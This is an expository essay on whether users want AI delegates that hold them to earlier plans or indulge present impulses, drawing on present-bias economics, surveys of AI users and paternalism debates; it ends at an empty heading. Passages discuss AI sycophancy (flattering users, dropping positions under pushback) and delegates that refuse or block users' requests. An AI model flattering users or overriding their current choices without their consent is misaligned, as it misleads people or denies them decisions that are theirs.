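# Whether users want AI delegates that side with their long-run plans

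## Long-run plans, impulses and what an AI delegate can do about them

An AI delegate is an AI system that chooses or acts on a user's behalf, such as by ordering groceries, answering invitations or moving money between accounts. People often plan one thing and want another when the moment comes, and a delegate given both instructions can follow only one. Economists have studied this conflict since the 1950s, mostly in connection with saving, dieting and addiction, and their models provide precise terms for asking which instruction users want a delegate to follow.

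Suppose a user tells an AI agent on Sunday to keep weekday evenings for study, then on Tuesday evening, when tired, asks it to order food and queue a series. The Sunday instruction expresses a long-run plan, which is what a person decides in advance that they want their later self to do. The Tuesday request expresses an impulse, which is what the person wants at the moment of acting when that conflicts with the plan. A patient delegate follows the plan, an indulgent delegate follows the impulse, and the two behave identically when there is no conflict.

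Requests like these are close to what people already use AI for. *Cash or Comfort?* (2025), an experiment in which six language models decided for a user how much money would justify an inconvenience, cites a report that ranked organizing one's life as the second most common use of generative AI that year. *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, describes assistants that turn a user's goals into sequences of actions and adapt their decisions to the user's habits over time. Adapting to habits can favor a user's impulses over their long-run plans. If a user plans to study every Tuesday but keeps giving up, a delegate that learns only from habits will gradually start to indulge the impulse to quit, even though no one asked it to.

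### The planner and the doer

Richard Thaler, who won the 2017 Nobel prize in economics, traced his interest in self-control to a bowl of cashews. In his Nobel lecture, published by Chicago Booth, he recalls putting the nuts out at a dinner for fellow economics graduate students, watching half the bowl disappear, and taking the rest to the kitchen. The guests thanked him, then wondered why they were glad, since in standard economic theory an extra option can't harm someone who is free to decline it.

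Thaler and Shefrin (1981), in *An Economic Theory of Self-Control*, answered by modeling a person as two parties. A farsighted planner cares about satisfaction over a lifetime, while a myopic doer cares only about the present and controls what the person does. Their relationship resembles that of an employer and an employee with different interests. The planner can either set rules or remove options, as Thaler did with the nuts, or make the doer feel guilty enough to stop, which works but makes every bite less enjoyable.

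In Thaler and Shefrin's model, the planner can enlist an AI delegate to help. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Richard Thaler's Contributions to Behavioral Economics* (2017) points out that the model's two selves exist at the same time, whereas an older line of work, begun by the economist Robert Strotz in 1956, sets a person's present self against their future selves. The difference affects what a delegate might achieve by talking to the user. If the planner from Sunday is still there on Tuesday, a reminder may help it prevail. If the user simply has different preferences by Tuesday, the delegate is reminding them of something they already know and now care less about.

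### Present bias

The model of conflict over time that economists use most often has two parameters. Laibson, in *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting* (1997), applied it to saving, and O'Donoghue and Rabin, in *Doing It Now or Later* (1999), to tasks that people put off and treats that they take too soon. It values a course of action at time t as

Uₜ = uₜ + β(δuₜ₊₁ + δ²uₜ₊₂ + δ³uₜ₊₃ + …)

The formula counts the satisfaction a person gets now at full value, discounts later satisfaction by the same factor δ for each period of waiting, and multiplies the sum of all discounted later satisfaction by β. Present bias means that β is below 1, so everything later than now loses the same extra fraction of its value, whether it comes tomorrow or next year.

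Ordinary impatience, the δ in the formula, cannot explain this alone. *Present Bias* (O'Donoghue and Rabin, 2015) gives the example of somebody who cares 1 percent more about today than about tomorrow. If that rate compounded daily, a year's delay would reduce the value of anything to 2.6 percent of what it is worth today, and nobody cares nearly forty times as much about today as about a day next year. Impatience noticeable over a single day must therefore come mostly from a special weight on the present.

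Such a weight makes people reverse their decisions. Suppose that β is 0.7 and that there is no other discounting, so δ is 1. By studying, the student gives up a pleasant evening worth 10 at the time and gains benefits worth 13 later.

- On Sunday, both cost and payoff lie in the future, so β shrinks both. The task is worth 0.7 × (13 − 10) = 2.1, and the user plans to do it.
- On Tuesday, the cost is immediate and only the payoff shrinks. The payoff counts as 0.7 × 13 = 9.1 against a cost of 10, and the user skips the task.

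The task hasn't changed, and the user has learned nothing new. The reversal happens for any β below 10/13, or about 0.77. A person with a β of 0.8 would be tempted by the sofa on Tuesday but would study anyway.

The 10 and the 13 are amounts of satisfaction. O'Donoghue and Rabin warn against applying the formula to payments, because the date of a payment is often a poor guide to when a person enjoys what the money buys or misses what it could have bought. When a delegate orders the food with a credit card, the user gets it tonight but mostly gives up other things later to pay for it.

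Economists don't agree on whether Sunday's valuation is the right one. O'Donoghue and Rabin argue for judging a person's welfare by the long-run view, which sets β to 1 and makes the task worth 3. A user could fully accept that standard of welfare and still not want software to enforce the long-run view.

### Who sees the lapse coming

On Sunday the user also has a belief about how present-biased they will be on Tuesday. In *Choice and Procrastination*, O'Donoghue and Rabin (2000) write this belief as β̂ ("beta-hat"). A sophisticated user foresees the bias fully (β̂ = β). A naive user does not foresee it at all (β̂ = 1) and expects to carry out every plan. A partially naive user foresees the bias but underestimates it, so β̂ lies between β and 1. All three behave the same way on Tuesday if no delegate intervenes.

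| User | β | β̂ | Expected value of the payoff on Tuesday, against a cost of 10 | Prediction on Sunday | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated | 0.7 | 0.7 | 9.1 | "I will skip it" | Skips |
| Partially naive | 0.7 | 0.9 | 11.7 | "I will do it" | Skips |
| Naive | 0.7 | 1 | 13 | "I will do it" | Skips |

Partially naive people can still foresee a lapse. With a β̂ of 0.75, the user would expect the payoff to count as 9.75, still less than 10, and would correctly predict skipping. With a β̂ above 0.77, the user would wrongly predict following through, so a fairly small error about oneself can remove the whole reason for wanting help. O'Donoghue and Rabin assume that experience does not completely correct this error, and that even people who come to recognize their general weakness go on underestimating it case by case. Experiments have tried to measure how large β and β̂ are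 in practice.

Users who foresee a lapse have a motive to commit themselves in advance. *Commitment Devices* (Bryan, Karlan and Nelson, 2009) defines a commitment device as any arrangement that a person enters to make it easier to fulfill their own future plans. Such a device may restrict later choices or attach a penalty to them. The paper calls a device hard if breaking it brings a real penalty, such as a forfeited deposit, and soft if the consequences are only psychological, as with a promise to a friend. In the example, a sophisticated user would give up as much as 2.1 on Sunday to make sure of Tuesday's studying, while a naive user would give up nothing.

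Human delegates have long helped people keep to their long-run plans. Strotz, whom Laibson quotes, saw the financial managers hired by actors and other high earners as the logical conclusion of wanting to limit one's own spending. But a wish for restraint is hard to infer from behavior alone. O'Donoghue and Rabin observe that someone who keeps buying snacks in small, expensive packets may be trying not to overeat, or may wrongly predict each time that they won't want many.

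### Five forms of patience

A patient delegate can hold a user to a plan with very different degrees of force. The numbers in the example help to compare them, because the impulse outweighs the plan by only 0.9 on Tuesday.

The mildest thing the agent can do is remind the user of Sunday's plan before ordering the food. In the present-bias model, this changes nothing unless the user had forgotten the plan. In Thaler and Shefrin's model, the reminder can make the user feel guilty enough to keep to the plan if the guilt exceeds 0.9, but a user who orders anyway enjoys the evening less.

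Delaying has stronger support in theory. Suppose the agent accepts requests for a free evening only if they come a day ahead. The evening's pleasure and its later cost are then both in the future, so β discounts both, and the user compares them as they did on Sunday and chooses to study. O'Donoghue and Rabin note that a present-biased person decides like anyone else when neither costs nor rewards are immediate. Laibson's model of saving relies on the same mechanism, with an asset that pays out only one period after the owner decides to sell. The model does not specify how long a period is, so we can't tell from it whether twenty minutes would be enough for a food order.

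Asking for confirmation repeats a question the user has just answered, so it works mainly by adding effort. If confirming takes effort worth more than 0.9, the user won't act on the impulse. Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025) discuss similar "friction by design" in *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, but the barriers they describe are meant to discourage people from relying on AI so much that their own skills decline.

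If a delegate refuses an order, the user can still open a delivery app, so the refusal works only if doing that is enough trouble to deter them. The user can also tell the delegate to forget the plan they made on Sunday. Laibson raises the equivalent problem for savings contracts with an outside agent, since the saver can renegotiate them later and American courts generally will not enforce penalties meant only to deter a breach. A delegate that refuses therefore needs a rule about when and how the user may cancel the plan, because if one sentence on Tuesday is enough, the refusal amounts to a request for confirmation.

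Finally, the delegate can act without asking. It might block the streaming account at six, or move part of a salary into savings before the user sees the money. This can secure the whole 2.1 when the delegate can do the task itself, which is true of saving but not of studying.

In all five forms, Tuesday's request might not be an impulse, a possibility the arithmetic leaves out. The exam may have moved, the user may be ill, or Sunday's plan may have been absurd from the start. A patient delegate has to tell a lapse from a change of mind, usually from a short message, and a wrong guess does more harm when the delegate's methods are more forceful.

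Developers can to some extent choose how patient a delegate is. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues, 2025) gave language models choices between sooner and later rewards and measured how far present-oriented or future-oriented prompts shifted their answers. *From Delegates to Trustees* (2025) compares two ways of having a model vote for a person. Its "delegate" predicts how the person would vote, and its "trustee" estimates the short-term and long-term consequences for that person and weighs them. A patient delegate, in the sense used for the student, takes the plan from the user's own earlier instruction, so it needs neither a prediction of what the user would choose nor a theory of what is good for the user.

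### What people say and what they choose

Evidence about which delegate users want includes stated demand, which is what people say they want from an assistant, and revealed demand, which is what they choose, pay for or keep using. Economists usually trust revealed demand more, since people can say they want something without acting on it, but present bias weakens the case for doing so.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, describe a party guest who absent-mindedly empties a bowl of chips. A host who infers that the guest loves chips will refill the bowl, even though the guest may be hoping someone will take it away. In their model of an online platform, an impulsive self keeps the user scrolling whenever an item appeals to it, and a forward-looking self gets to decide whether to leave only when an item does not. Time on the platform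 can then rise while the user gets less out of it. This can happen even if the company only wants to make users happy, because it infers what they want from engagement, meaning measured use such as time spent or return visits.

The timing of a choice therefore matters as much as whether it is real rather than hypothetical. A student who pays on Sunday for an agent that will refuse Tuesday's request reveals a demand for patience, but may reveal a demand for indulgence by switching to a more obliging agent on Tuesday. A company that counts only Tuesday's clicks will miss the demand for patience. Stated demand is also weak evidence, because people can tell a survey that they want to be held to their plans without giving anything up.

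### Agreeing with a user and giving in to one

Much of the research on what people want from AI assistants concerns sycophancy, an AI's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user more than the situation warrants. Sycophancy overlaps with indulgence but is not the same thing. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) draws on AI researcher Ajeya Cotra's description of sycophants as people who will do anything to make you "short-term happy" whatever the long-term consequences. That description would fit an indulgent delegate equally well. In *Beyond Tools* (2025), a study of heavy users of language models, two participants turned to a model for reassurance about impulse purchases. A model that tells such a user the purchase is sensible both flatters the user's judgment and encourages the impulse.

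Most definitions of sycophancy, however, concern what a model says and whether it is sound. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) defines it as affirming a user's beliefs, preferences or self-image at the expense of independent judgment. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) separates flattery from agreement with a false claim, such as a user's belief that 18 − 12 is 5. A model that agrees with that user endorses an error. A delegate that grants the student's request for food and a series endorses no error, but it departs from the student's own earlier instruction.

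Indulgence and sycophancy can occur separately. An agent could tell the student frankly that the evening off is a mistake and still order the food, which is indulgent but honest. Another could praise a hopeless plan to study until midnight five days a week and then enforce it strictly. Among the forms of sycophancy that *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) lists, the closest to indulgence is abandoning a well-reasoned position because the user pushed back without offering new information. A patient delegate that drops Sunday's plan at the first complaint does something similar. But a model that yields on a matter of fact is doing its job worse, while a delegate that yields on how the user spends an evening may only be respecting the user's right to decide.

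This limits what experiments with agreeable and challenging chatbots can establish about delegates. People who prefer the agreeable chatbot may dislike being contradicted, the other chatbot's tone, or a stranger's unrequested opinion. These reactions may not carry over to an agent that quotes their own instruction back to them. Unless participants made a plan beforehand, the experiments also have no earlier preference to compare with their choice. The findings are still relevant, because in both settings people weigh a small displeasure now against a later benefit. If people will not tolerate an assistant that disagrees with them, they may not tolerate one that turns down their dinner order either, though watching them choose between a patient delegate and an indulgent one would be stronger evidence.

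## The view that people want to be held to their plans

Supporters of patient delegates believe that if a student decides on Sunday to study on Tuesday, the Sunday decision is the instruction an assistant should follow. They expect many people to choose an assistant that holds them to such decisions, if it is offered before temptation arises. *Whose Ally Is Your Agent* (Schrage, 2026) applies this idea to AI agents, arguing that an agent that makes impulsive decisions easier shapes people differently from one that slows them down so they can reflect. Schrage expects agents that draw out a user's commitments to strengthen the user's capacity to act over time, though they may feel slower at first. Agents built for convenience, in this view, can weaken judgment even while they raise productivity.

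Kirk and colleagues describe a trade-off between present and future selves. They ask whether an AI should cater to a user's immediate preferences or challenge them for the user's long-term benefit, and how to weigh well-being now against well-being later. They argue that instant help may satisfy a person's need for competence only shallowly, because competence also includes the ability to change one's own behavior and surroundings. A system designed for personal development may therefore cause some discomfort now for later growth, and could help people become more like the people they want to be.

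They attach the condition that the user should be seeking this kind of influence. The user then decides what to be held to, and developers don't have to guess what is good for people. But this makes the view depend on how many users would seek such influence. Kirk and colleagues also warn that an AI can gradually change its user's preferences, so a delegate that helps write Sunday's plan could end up enforcing an aim it had suggested.

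### What a user with foresight would pay

The present-bias model predicts how much users would pay to be held to their plans. In the running example, where β is 0.7, a sophisticated user foresees skipping Tuesday's studying and would pay up to 2.1 on Sunday for a delegate that makes sure it gets done. That limit assumes the user feels the payment on Sunday. If they feel it only later, such as when next month's card bill arrives, β discounts the fee as well as the benefit and cost of studying, and the limit rises to 3, the benefit of 13 minus the cost of 10. On Tuesday evening, when the user values skipping 0.9 more than studying, they would pay up to 0.9 to be rid of the delegate. A company selling such delegates should therefore expect users to sign up before they are tempted and cancel while they are.

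More generally, take a task with a later benefit B and a smaller immediate cost C. The most that a user will pay in advance is

β(B − C) if β̂B < C, and nothing otherwise.

A user's perceived bias β̂ determines whether they will pay at all, and if they do, their true bias β determines how much. In the example, demand falls to zero once β̂ reaches about 0.77. A user with a β̂ of 0.8 expects the payoff to count as 10.4 on Tuesday, so they pay nothing because they predict that they will study. If their β is also 0.7, they will skip studying and lose 2.1, as the sophisticated user would have.

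Demand is less sensitive to overconfidence when some evenings are harder than others. Suppose that on half of all Tuesdays the user is tired and studying costs 12. A user with a β̂ of 0.8 expects to give up on those evenings, because 10.4 is less than 12, and values help with each of them at 0.7 × (13 − 12) = 0.7. The user doesn't know which Tuesdays will be hard, so would pay 0.35 a week for a delegate that is actually worth 1.4. A fully naive user would still pay nothing. The view can therefore accommodate considerable overconfidence, as long as people expect to fail some of the time.

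### What users hope for and what they fear

Surveys can at least show whether people have long-run aims for their use of AI and notice when they fall short. In *AI and Agency*, Iyer, Xu and colleagues (2026) start from the difference between the long-term preferences people express and their immediate, often regretted, desires. They ran two studies with a nationally representative sample of American generative AI users. The first examined how people aspired to use AI and where it had given them abilities they wanted. Users mainly valued AI for completing tasks, gathering information and learning, and these were also the main benefits they reported. Social and emotional benefits were less common and less important to them.

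In the second study, users who felt more able to shape a model's output also felt more in control of their experience and reported larger gains in what they could do. Iyer and colleagues conclude that designers should make user agency a primary principle. The study's result is a correlation, though, and people who are good at using AI may both steer it better and get more out of it. It also doesn't settle whether users want delegates that hold them to their plans, because a user can exercise control by setting a rule in advance or by overruling it later.

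*What 81,000 people want from AI*, a study by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, put a more open question to a much larger group. During one week of December 2025, a version of Claude interviewed 80,508 Claude users in 159 countries and asked what AI would do for them if they could wave a magic wand. Anthropic then used Claude to sort each answer under one main heading. Personal transformation accounted for 13.7 percent and learning and growth for 8.4 percent, and Anthropic describes about a fifth of all the answers as being about becoming someone better. Another 13.5 percent wanted help with managing their lives. Many people who struggle with planning and focus described AI as scaffolding that helped them follow through on tasks. Of all the results, this comes closest to a patient delegate.

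The interviewer also asked how AI could develop in ways that went against what people valued. Respondents could raise several worries. Losing skills or the habit of thinking for themselves worried 16.3 percent, while 11.2 percent mentioned dependency and other harms to well-being, and 10.8 percent mentioned sycophancy. One South Korean respondent had earned excellent grades by memorizing an AI's answers and felt guilty about it. But 11.7 percent complained of AI that is too restricted, including paternalistic filters, which is about the same share as mentioned sycophancy.

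These were active users who had already found Claude worth using and chose to be interviewed, and the interviewer asked about hopes before fears. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026), a national survey of American adults conducted for Elon University in May 2026, suggests that the unease extends beyond such enthusiasts. Among users of large language models, 51 percent said they felt lazy or took easy shortcuts at least some of the time when using them, and 39 percent said they were becoming overly dependent on them for answers.

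Anthropic's *Wellbeing and AI use* (2026), a study of about 2,000 Claude users, found that people's approach to AI tended to track their well-being more closely than how much they used Claude did. Well-being also varied with how intentional their use was. A supporter of patient delegates would expect this, but it may just be easier to use AI deliberately when life is going well.

### What instant help costs

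There is little reason to want an AI that does anything other than what people ask unless granting their requests does lasting harm. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) looked for such harm in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, which reports three randomized trials with 1,222 participants. They describe current AI systems as short-sighted collaborators that answer at once and almost never refuse, unlike a good mentor, who knows when not to help.

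In the first trial, everyone worked through 12 fraction problems. One group had GPT-5 in a sidebar, which had been given each solution in advance, so participants could get it by typing "answer?". The researchers then removed the AI without warning and gave both groups the same three problems to solve alone. Participants could skip any problem and were not penalized for wrong answers, so Liu and colleagues treat skipping as a measure of giving up. The second trial repeated the design with a pretest, and the third used reading comprehension. The table gives results for the final three problems. Cohen's d is the gap between the groups in standard deviations.

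| Trial | People analyzed | Solved: AI group vs. control | d | Skipped: AI group vs. control | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% vs. 74% | −0.45 | 20% vs. 11% | 0.27 |
| Fractions with pretest | 585 | 71% vs. 77% | −0.20 | 10% vs. 7% | 0.10 (not significant) |
| Reading | 168 | 76% vs. 89% | −0.42 | 8% vs. 1% | 0.42 |

The second trial on fractions deserves more weight than the first. In the first, the researchers excluded people who solved fewer than three of the practice problems, but weak participants in the AI group could pass that test by copying answers. This probably made the gap between the groups look larger than it was. The second trial used a pretest that removed this problem. Its loss in performance was less than half as large, and the difference in skipping was too small to distinguish from chance.

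Results also varied with how people used the AI. In the second trial, 61 percent of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers. They later solved 65 percent of the problems, compared with 76 percent for people who had asked for hints and 77 percent for the control group. They also skipped problems more often than either group. All three groups had done about equally well on the pretest. But participants chose how to use the AI, so those who asked for answers may have cared less about the task from the start.

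Liu and colleagues suggest that quick answers change people's sense of how long a task should take, which makes working alone feel harder and asking again more attractive. But their sessions lasted about 15 minutes and they tested people immediately afterwards, so nobody knows yet whether the effect lasts or builds up. The participants also hadn't planned to improve at fractions. They were earning a few dollars for an online study and may have had no long-run plan for the AI to undermine, so a quick answer could have been exactly what they needed. The trials show that instant help can have a delayed downside, and a patient delegate is useful to people who want to avoid it.

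Some downsides of AI help may be even harder to notice when people ask for it. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, randomly assigned 625 ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either one day or fourteen. The longer break slightly reduced loneliness and led people to spend more time with others, partly because they asked other people for help they would otherwise have sought from AI. Most participants had used AI mainly to get things done, and few would have thought of spending less time with others as a downside.

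### Temptations that people resist

In the present-bias model, an option that a person expects to turn down does no harm, so they would pay nothing to have it removed. *Taking the Easy Way Out* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2026) assumes that resisting is unpleasant, so a person might pay to remove even an option they expect to turn down. Similarly, Thaler and Shefrin's planner could restrain the doer only by making it feel guilty.

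They model a junior researcher who chooses in each period between a short project, which pays 1 at once if it succeeds, and a long project, which pays more but only in the next period. G stands for the long project's payoff after ordinary discounting. An unskilled researcher succeeds with probability p_N when working alone and with a higher probability p_A when using AI. Working alone also teaches the skill, after which success is certain, while using AI leaves the researcher unskilled. Finally, self-control costs

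α(τ − r)²

where τ is the largest immediate payoff the researcher could expect from any available option, r is the expected immediate payoff of the option they choose, and α measures how hard they find it to resist. AI raises τ, and τ counts whether or not the researcher uses the AI.

Suppose that p_N is 0.5, p_A is 0.8, G is 1.6 and α is 1. The long project done alone is then worth 0.5 × 1.6 = 0.8 before the cost of self-control. Without AI, the best immediate payoff that the researcher passes up is 0.5, so self-control costs 0.25. With AI available, they pass up 0.8, and self-control costs 0.64. The same calculation for every option gives these values for one period:

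| Choice of the unskilled researcher | No AI available | AI available |
|---|---|---|
| Short project, alone | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| Long project, alone | 0.55 | 0.16 |
| Short project, with AI | – | 0.80 |
| Long project, with AI | – | 0.64 |

Without AI, the researcher chooses the long project, learns the skill and earns 1 in every later period. Once AI arrives, the outcome depends on the discount factor δ, the weight the researcher gives to each following period. With G held at 1.6, there are three cases.

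- If δ is below about 0.56, the researcher uses AI for short projects, never learns the skill and is better off than before.
- If δ is between about 0.56 and 0.66, the researcher does the same but is worse off than if AI had never arrived. Fudenberg and Levine call the switch from long projects to AI-assisted short ones discouragement.
- If δ is above about 0.66, the researcher turns the AI down and learns the skill, but is still worse off, because working alone now takes more self-control. They also switch from the long project to the short one, which Fudenberg and Levine call reversal.

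A patient researcher in the last group would give up as much as 0.14 in the first period (0.55 − 0.41) to keep the AI out of reach while learning. The case for patient delegates therefore also applies to people who don't expect to lapse. They may want help because sticking to a plan is unpleasant when an easier option is always available, as it was for the dinner guests who thanked Thaler for removing the cashews.

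AI can harm learning in another way when α is lower, because an impatient researcher may keep choosing long projects but hand them to the AI. AI can also promote learning. If long projects have very high payoffs, some researchers would rather stay unskilled, because skill brings larger immediate temptations. AI can make being unskilled less attractive and push them to learn, though Fudenberg and Levine point out that this leaves them worse off too.

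Some of these results depend on how quickly self-control becomes harder as the forgone payoff grows. If the difficulty rose only in direct proportion to that payoff, AI would make both unaided projects less attractive by the same amount, and reversal could not occur. The researcher would still find it hard to resist. The model also allows only for doing a task alone or handing it over entirely, which leaves out AI that gives hints. That omission matters because Liu and colleagues cite an earlier trial with high school students in which a tutor designed to guide them avoided part of the harm that ordinary GPT-4 did to later unaided work. Fudenberg and Levine recommend training rules and staged access to AI, which a patient delegate could apply for a single user.

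### Whether aspirations are too cheap to count

A skeptic can accept all these drawbacks and still doubt that people want to be held to their plans. Wishing for self-improvement with a magic wand takes no effort, and someone who wants to be fit may prefer a pill to a trainer. Anthropic's respondents named the results they hoped for, and from most of those answers we can't tell whether they would let an AI turn down their dinner order. Iyer and colleagues' finding that people value AI for learning leaves the same question open.

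Supporters can answer that some of these statements are unflattering. People tend to present themselves well in surveys, so admitting to laziness is better evidence than saying they want to grow. In Anthropic's interviews, people who valued emotional support from AI were also three times as likely as others to fear becoming dependent on it. They were worried about getting what they wanted, much like someone who hopes a temptation will be taken away. But people can worry about a temptation without asking anyone to refuse them.

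Supporters also have evidence from real choices. Some people accept commitment devices, and researchers have tested recommenders trained on the preferences people wish they had.

The user with a β̂ of 0.8 sincerely intends to study and says so in a survey, yet pays nothing for help, so a refusal to pay does not prove that the intention was insincere. But supporters cannot count this user as a customer, because the user would benefit from a patient delegate and sees no use for one. An AI delegate might change the user's mind by keeping a record. If it showed the user that they had skipped seven of the last ten Tuesdays, and this lowered their β̂ from 0.8 to 0.75, the most they would pay on Sunday would rise from nothing to 2.1.

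## The view that people want an assistant that leaves the decision to them

Some people may want an assistant that remembers Sunday's plan, and perhaps mentions it, but lets them make the decision on Tuesday. Such an assistant would be neither a patient delegate nor an indulgent one. It would often order the food, as an indulgent delegate would, but its user also decides how binding a plan should be and can ask for one that is hard to undo. Iyer and colleagues found that users who feel able to shape a model's output report larger gains, which fits this view, though steering an assistant takes effort.

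### A change of plan at the beach

The economist Robert Sugden (2018), in *Paternalism and Entrepreneurship*, imagines planning on a Friday to spend Saturday cleaning the patio and weeding. Saturday is sunny, so he goes to the coast instead. His favorite café still has crab sandwiches because the owner had read the forecast and bought extra crab for people who would come on impulse. In Thaler and Shefrin's terms, she served his doer and ignored his planner. Sugden argues that people have reason to value this kind of service and that competitive markets are good at providing it.

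Sugden's argument rests on his idea of a "continuing person", who is made up of the selves who act at each moment and regards future preferences as their own, even without knowing what they will be or liking them now. The self who plans on Sunday has no special authority over the self who acts on Tuesday. Such a person benefits from opportunity, meaning the chance to satisfy whatever preferences they have when they come to choose. In *A response to six comments on The Community of Advantage*, Sugden compares this to choosing a pension at 30. The saver can know that a larger pension is better than a smaller one without deciding whether to spend it on a cruise, on care or on a home for stray dogs.

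By the same reasoning, an AI delegate should keep its user's options open. It could even reserve a table by the sea for a user who plans to garden, as long as the user is free to ignore the reservation.

Christian Schubert objected in *Opportunity and Preference Learning* (2015) that this standard assumes people who reject every kind of self-constraint, and that such people are hardly convincing role models. Sugden, in a reply also titled *Opportunity and Preference Learning*, accepts that some people would choose outside constraints, for instance against addictive products, but thinks such cases are exceptional. He adds that people who keep their options open can still deliberate when the time comes, or cultivate better preferences in the meantime. He also says that his standard is for judging public policy, and that the worth of private self-constraint is a separate matter. His argument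 therefore counts against giving everybody a patient delegate on the assumption that they must want one, but not against a student who buys one.

### Whether the plan is the real preference

Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein make the opposite assumption in their book *Nudge* (2008), at least for people with self-control problems. A nudge steers people toward a choice without removing the alternatives, and Thaler and Sunstein say their nudges should make people better off "as judged by themselves".

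Sugden (2016), in *Do people really want to be nudged towards healthy lifestyles?*, finds two meanings in that phrase. It can refer to what people would choose with perfect information and self-control, but then an adviser has to work out what that would be, so the judgment is really the adviser's. Or it can refer to preferences that people acknowledge even while acting against them, like those of the guests who thanked Thaler for removing the cashews. Sugden accepts that those guests wanted the nudge but doubts that their attitude is common.

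Sugden imagines asking Jane, an overweight cafeteria customer, why she chooses cake over fruit. She could say that she can't resist it. She could also say that living to a great age doesn't appeal to her, that her grandparents were fat and lived long, or that experts keep changing their advice. Or she might say that she has resolved not to eat cake often but doesn't believe in being obsessive about resolutions. If she says this calmly, away from the counter, Sugden sees no grounds for claiming that choosing the cake goes against her own judgment.

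In *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, Sunstein (2017) replied that people commonly acknowledge self-control problems. In his online survey of about 200 people, 70 percent agreed that they had a self-control issue, "large or small", and 22 percent disagreed. He also cites surveys in which strong majorities in six countries endorsed nudges toward healthy lifestyles. In his view, a graphic warning strengthens the planner in a smoker who wants to quit and welcomes the warning. Sunstein compares nudges to a GPS device, which picks the route to a destination the driver has chosen.

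Sunstein's poll gives his argument less support than it needs. Most of those who agreed did so only "somewhat", and people can admit to a small problem without wanting someone else to manage it. The nudges that people endorse in surveys are also ones they can ignore. Sunstein also acknowledges that people may come to like whatever they are given. He describes a woman who is content with a basic health plan if enrolled in it, and equally content with an expensive plan if enrolled in that instead. If users adapt to AI delegates in this way, their satisfaction afterwards won't show which kind they would have chosen.

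In *Taking the New Year's Resolution Test seriously*, Grubiak, Isoni, Sugden and colleagues (2021) studied which side people take when they think calmly about the conflict between self-control and spontaneity. They showed 240 British adults 32 statements, half favoring self-control and half spontaneity, and asked how well they recognized themselves in each. On the 24 statements about everyday eating, exercise and leisure, the average score was 4.17 on a scale from 1 (spontaneity) to 7 (self-control), close to the midpoint of 4. A sizeable majority leaned toward self-control, but a large minority leaned toward spontaneity.

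Participants tended to agree that it is important to make long-term plans and stick to them (an average of 4.9 out of 7), but they agreed more strongly that occasional treats are an important source of happiness even if unhealthy (5.9). The sample was not representative, and the midpoint means an even balance only if the two sets of statements were equally easy to agree with. Still, the answers are hard to reconcile with a general wish for strict enforcement.

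A diary study by Liam Delaney and Leonhard Lades, which Grubiak and colleagues discuss, suggests how often enforcement would be unwelcome. On an average day, a participant had about ten desires that conflicted with a personal goal, tried to resist five or six of them, and failed twice. A delegate that blocked all ten would help with the two failures, but would also block four or five things the person had not tried to resist. In some of those cases the person may not have tried because they expected to fail, but others were presumably choices like Sugden's trip to the beach.

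### Leaving room for exceptions

Even people who want to be held to their plans can't foresee everything that might happen. *Commitment vs. Flexibility* (2006), by Manuel Amador, Iván Werning and George-Marios Angeletos, studies this problem for a saver who expects both temptations and real needs, which no outsider can tell apart. It finds that the best arrangement always includes a minimum amount to save and, under certain conditions, leaves every other decision to the saver.

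The running example shows what is at stake for an AI delegate. Suppose that with probability q something urgent comes up on Tuesday, such as a sick child, and studying costs 20 instead of 10. The later benefit is still 13, so even on Sunday the user would want to skip studying on such an evening. A rigid delegate enforces the plan regardless. It gains the user 2.1 on an ordinary Tuesday and loses them 0.7 × (20 − 13) = 4.9 on an urgent one, so on Sunday it is worth

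2.1(1 − q) − 4.9q = 2.1 − 7q

This is positive only if q is below 0.3. If emergencies are more frequent than that, the user is better off with no delegate, even though they will then never study.

Now suppose the user can override the delegate but immediately incurs a penalty k for doing so. On an ordinary Tuesday, they value skipping 0.9 more than studying, so any k above 0.9 stops the lapse. On an urgent Tuesday, they value skipping 20 − 9.1 = 10.9 more, so they will override if k is below 10.9. Any k between 0.9 and 10.9 therefore prevents the lapse and allows the justified exception. The user incurs the penalty only on urgent evenings, so the delegate is worth 2.1(1 − q) − 0.7kq on Sunday.

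| Probability of an urgent evening (q) | Value of a rigid delegate | Value of a delegate with an override cost of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.10 | 2.10 |
| 0.1 | 1.40 | 1.82 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 1.26 |
| 0.5 | −1.40 | 0.70 |

The range is wide because the two kinds of evening are so different. On the tired evenings in the earlier example, studying has a cost of 12, so skipping is worth 2.9 more than studying to the user on Tuesday, although the user on Sunday would still want to study. An override cost of 1 would not stop that lapse. An override cost of 3.9 would stop it and every other lapse, because present bias reduces the benefit of studying by exactly 3.9 (13 − 9.1). The user on Tuesday would then study whenever the cost of studying is less than 13, just as the user on Sunday wants. But the user also incurs the 3.9 in every real emergency. With q at 0.3 and no tired evenings, raising the override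 cost from 1 to 3.9 lowers the delegate's value from 1.26 to about 0.65.

Overriding the assistant could require effort, such as typing out a reason or phoning a friend. A fee on next month's bill would have to be larger than this immediate burden, at least 1.29 to stop the ordinary lapse, because β discounts the fee too.

A naive user, who expects to study on every ordinary Tuesday, sees no benefit in either kind of delegate. When q is 0.3, this user would expect to lose 1.47 by accepting the rigid delegate but only 0.21 by accepting the one with an override cost of 1. An override therefore makes a patient delegate easier to accept for people who don't think they need one.

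This view also brings Sugden and Sunstein closer together. Sunstein's reminders, warnings and defaults all leave people free to do otherwise, which is most of what Sugden asks for. They would probably still disagree about adding a hurdle meant only to deter. A hurdle the user asked for is the user's own choice, but Sugden's continuing person has reason to object to one that a company added for the user's own good.

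### How much people would hand over

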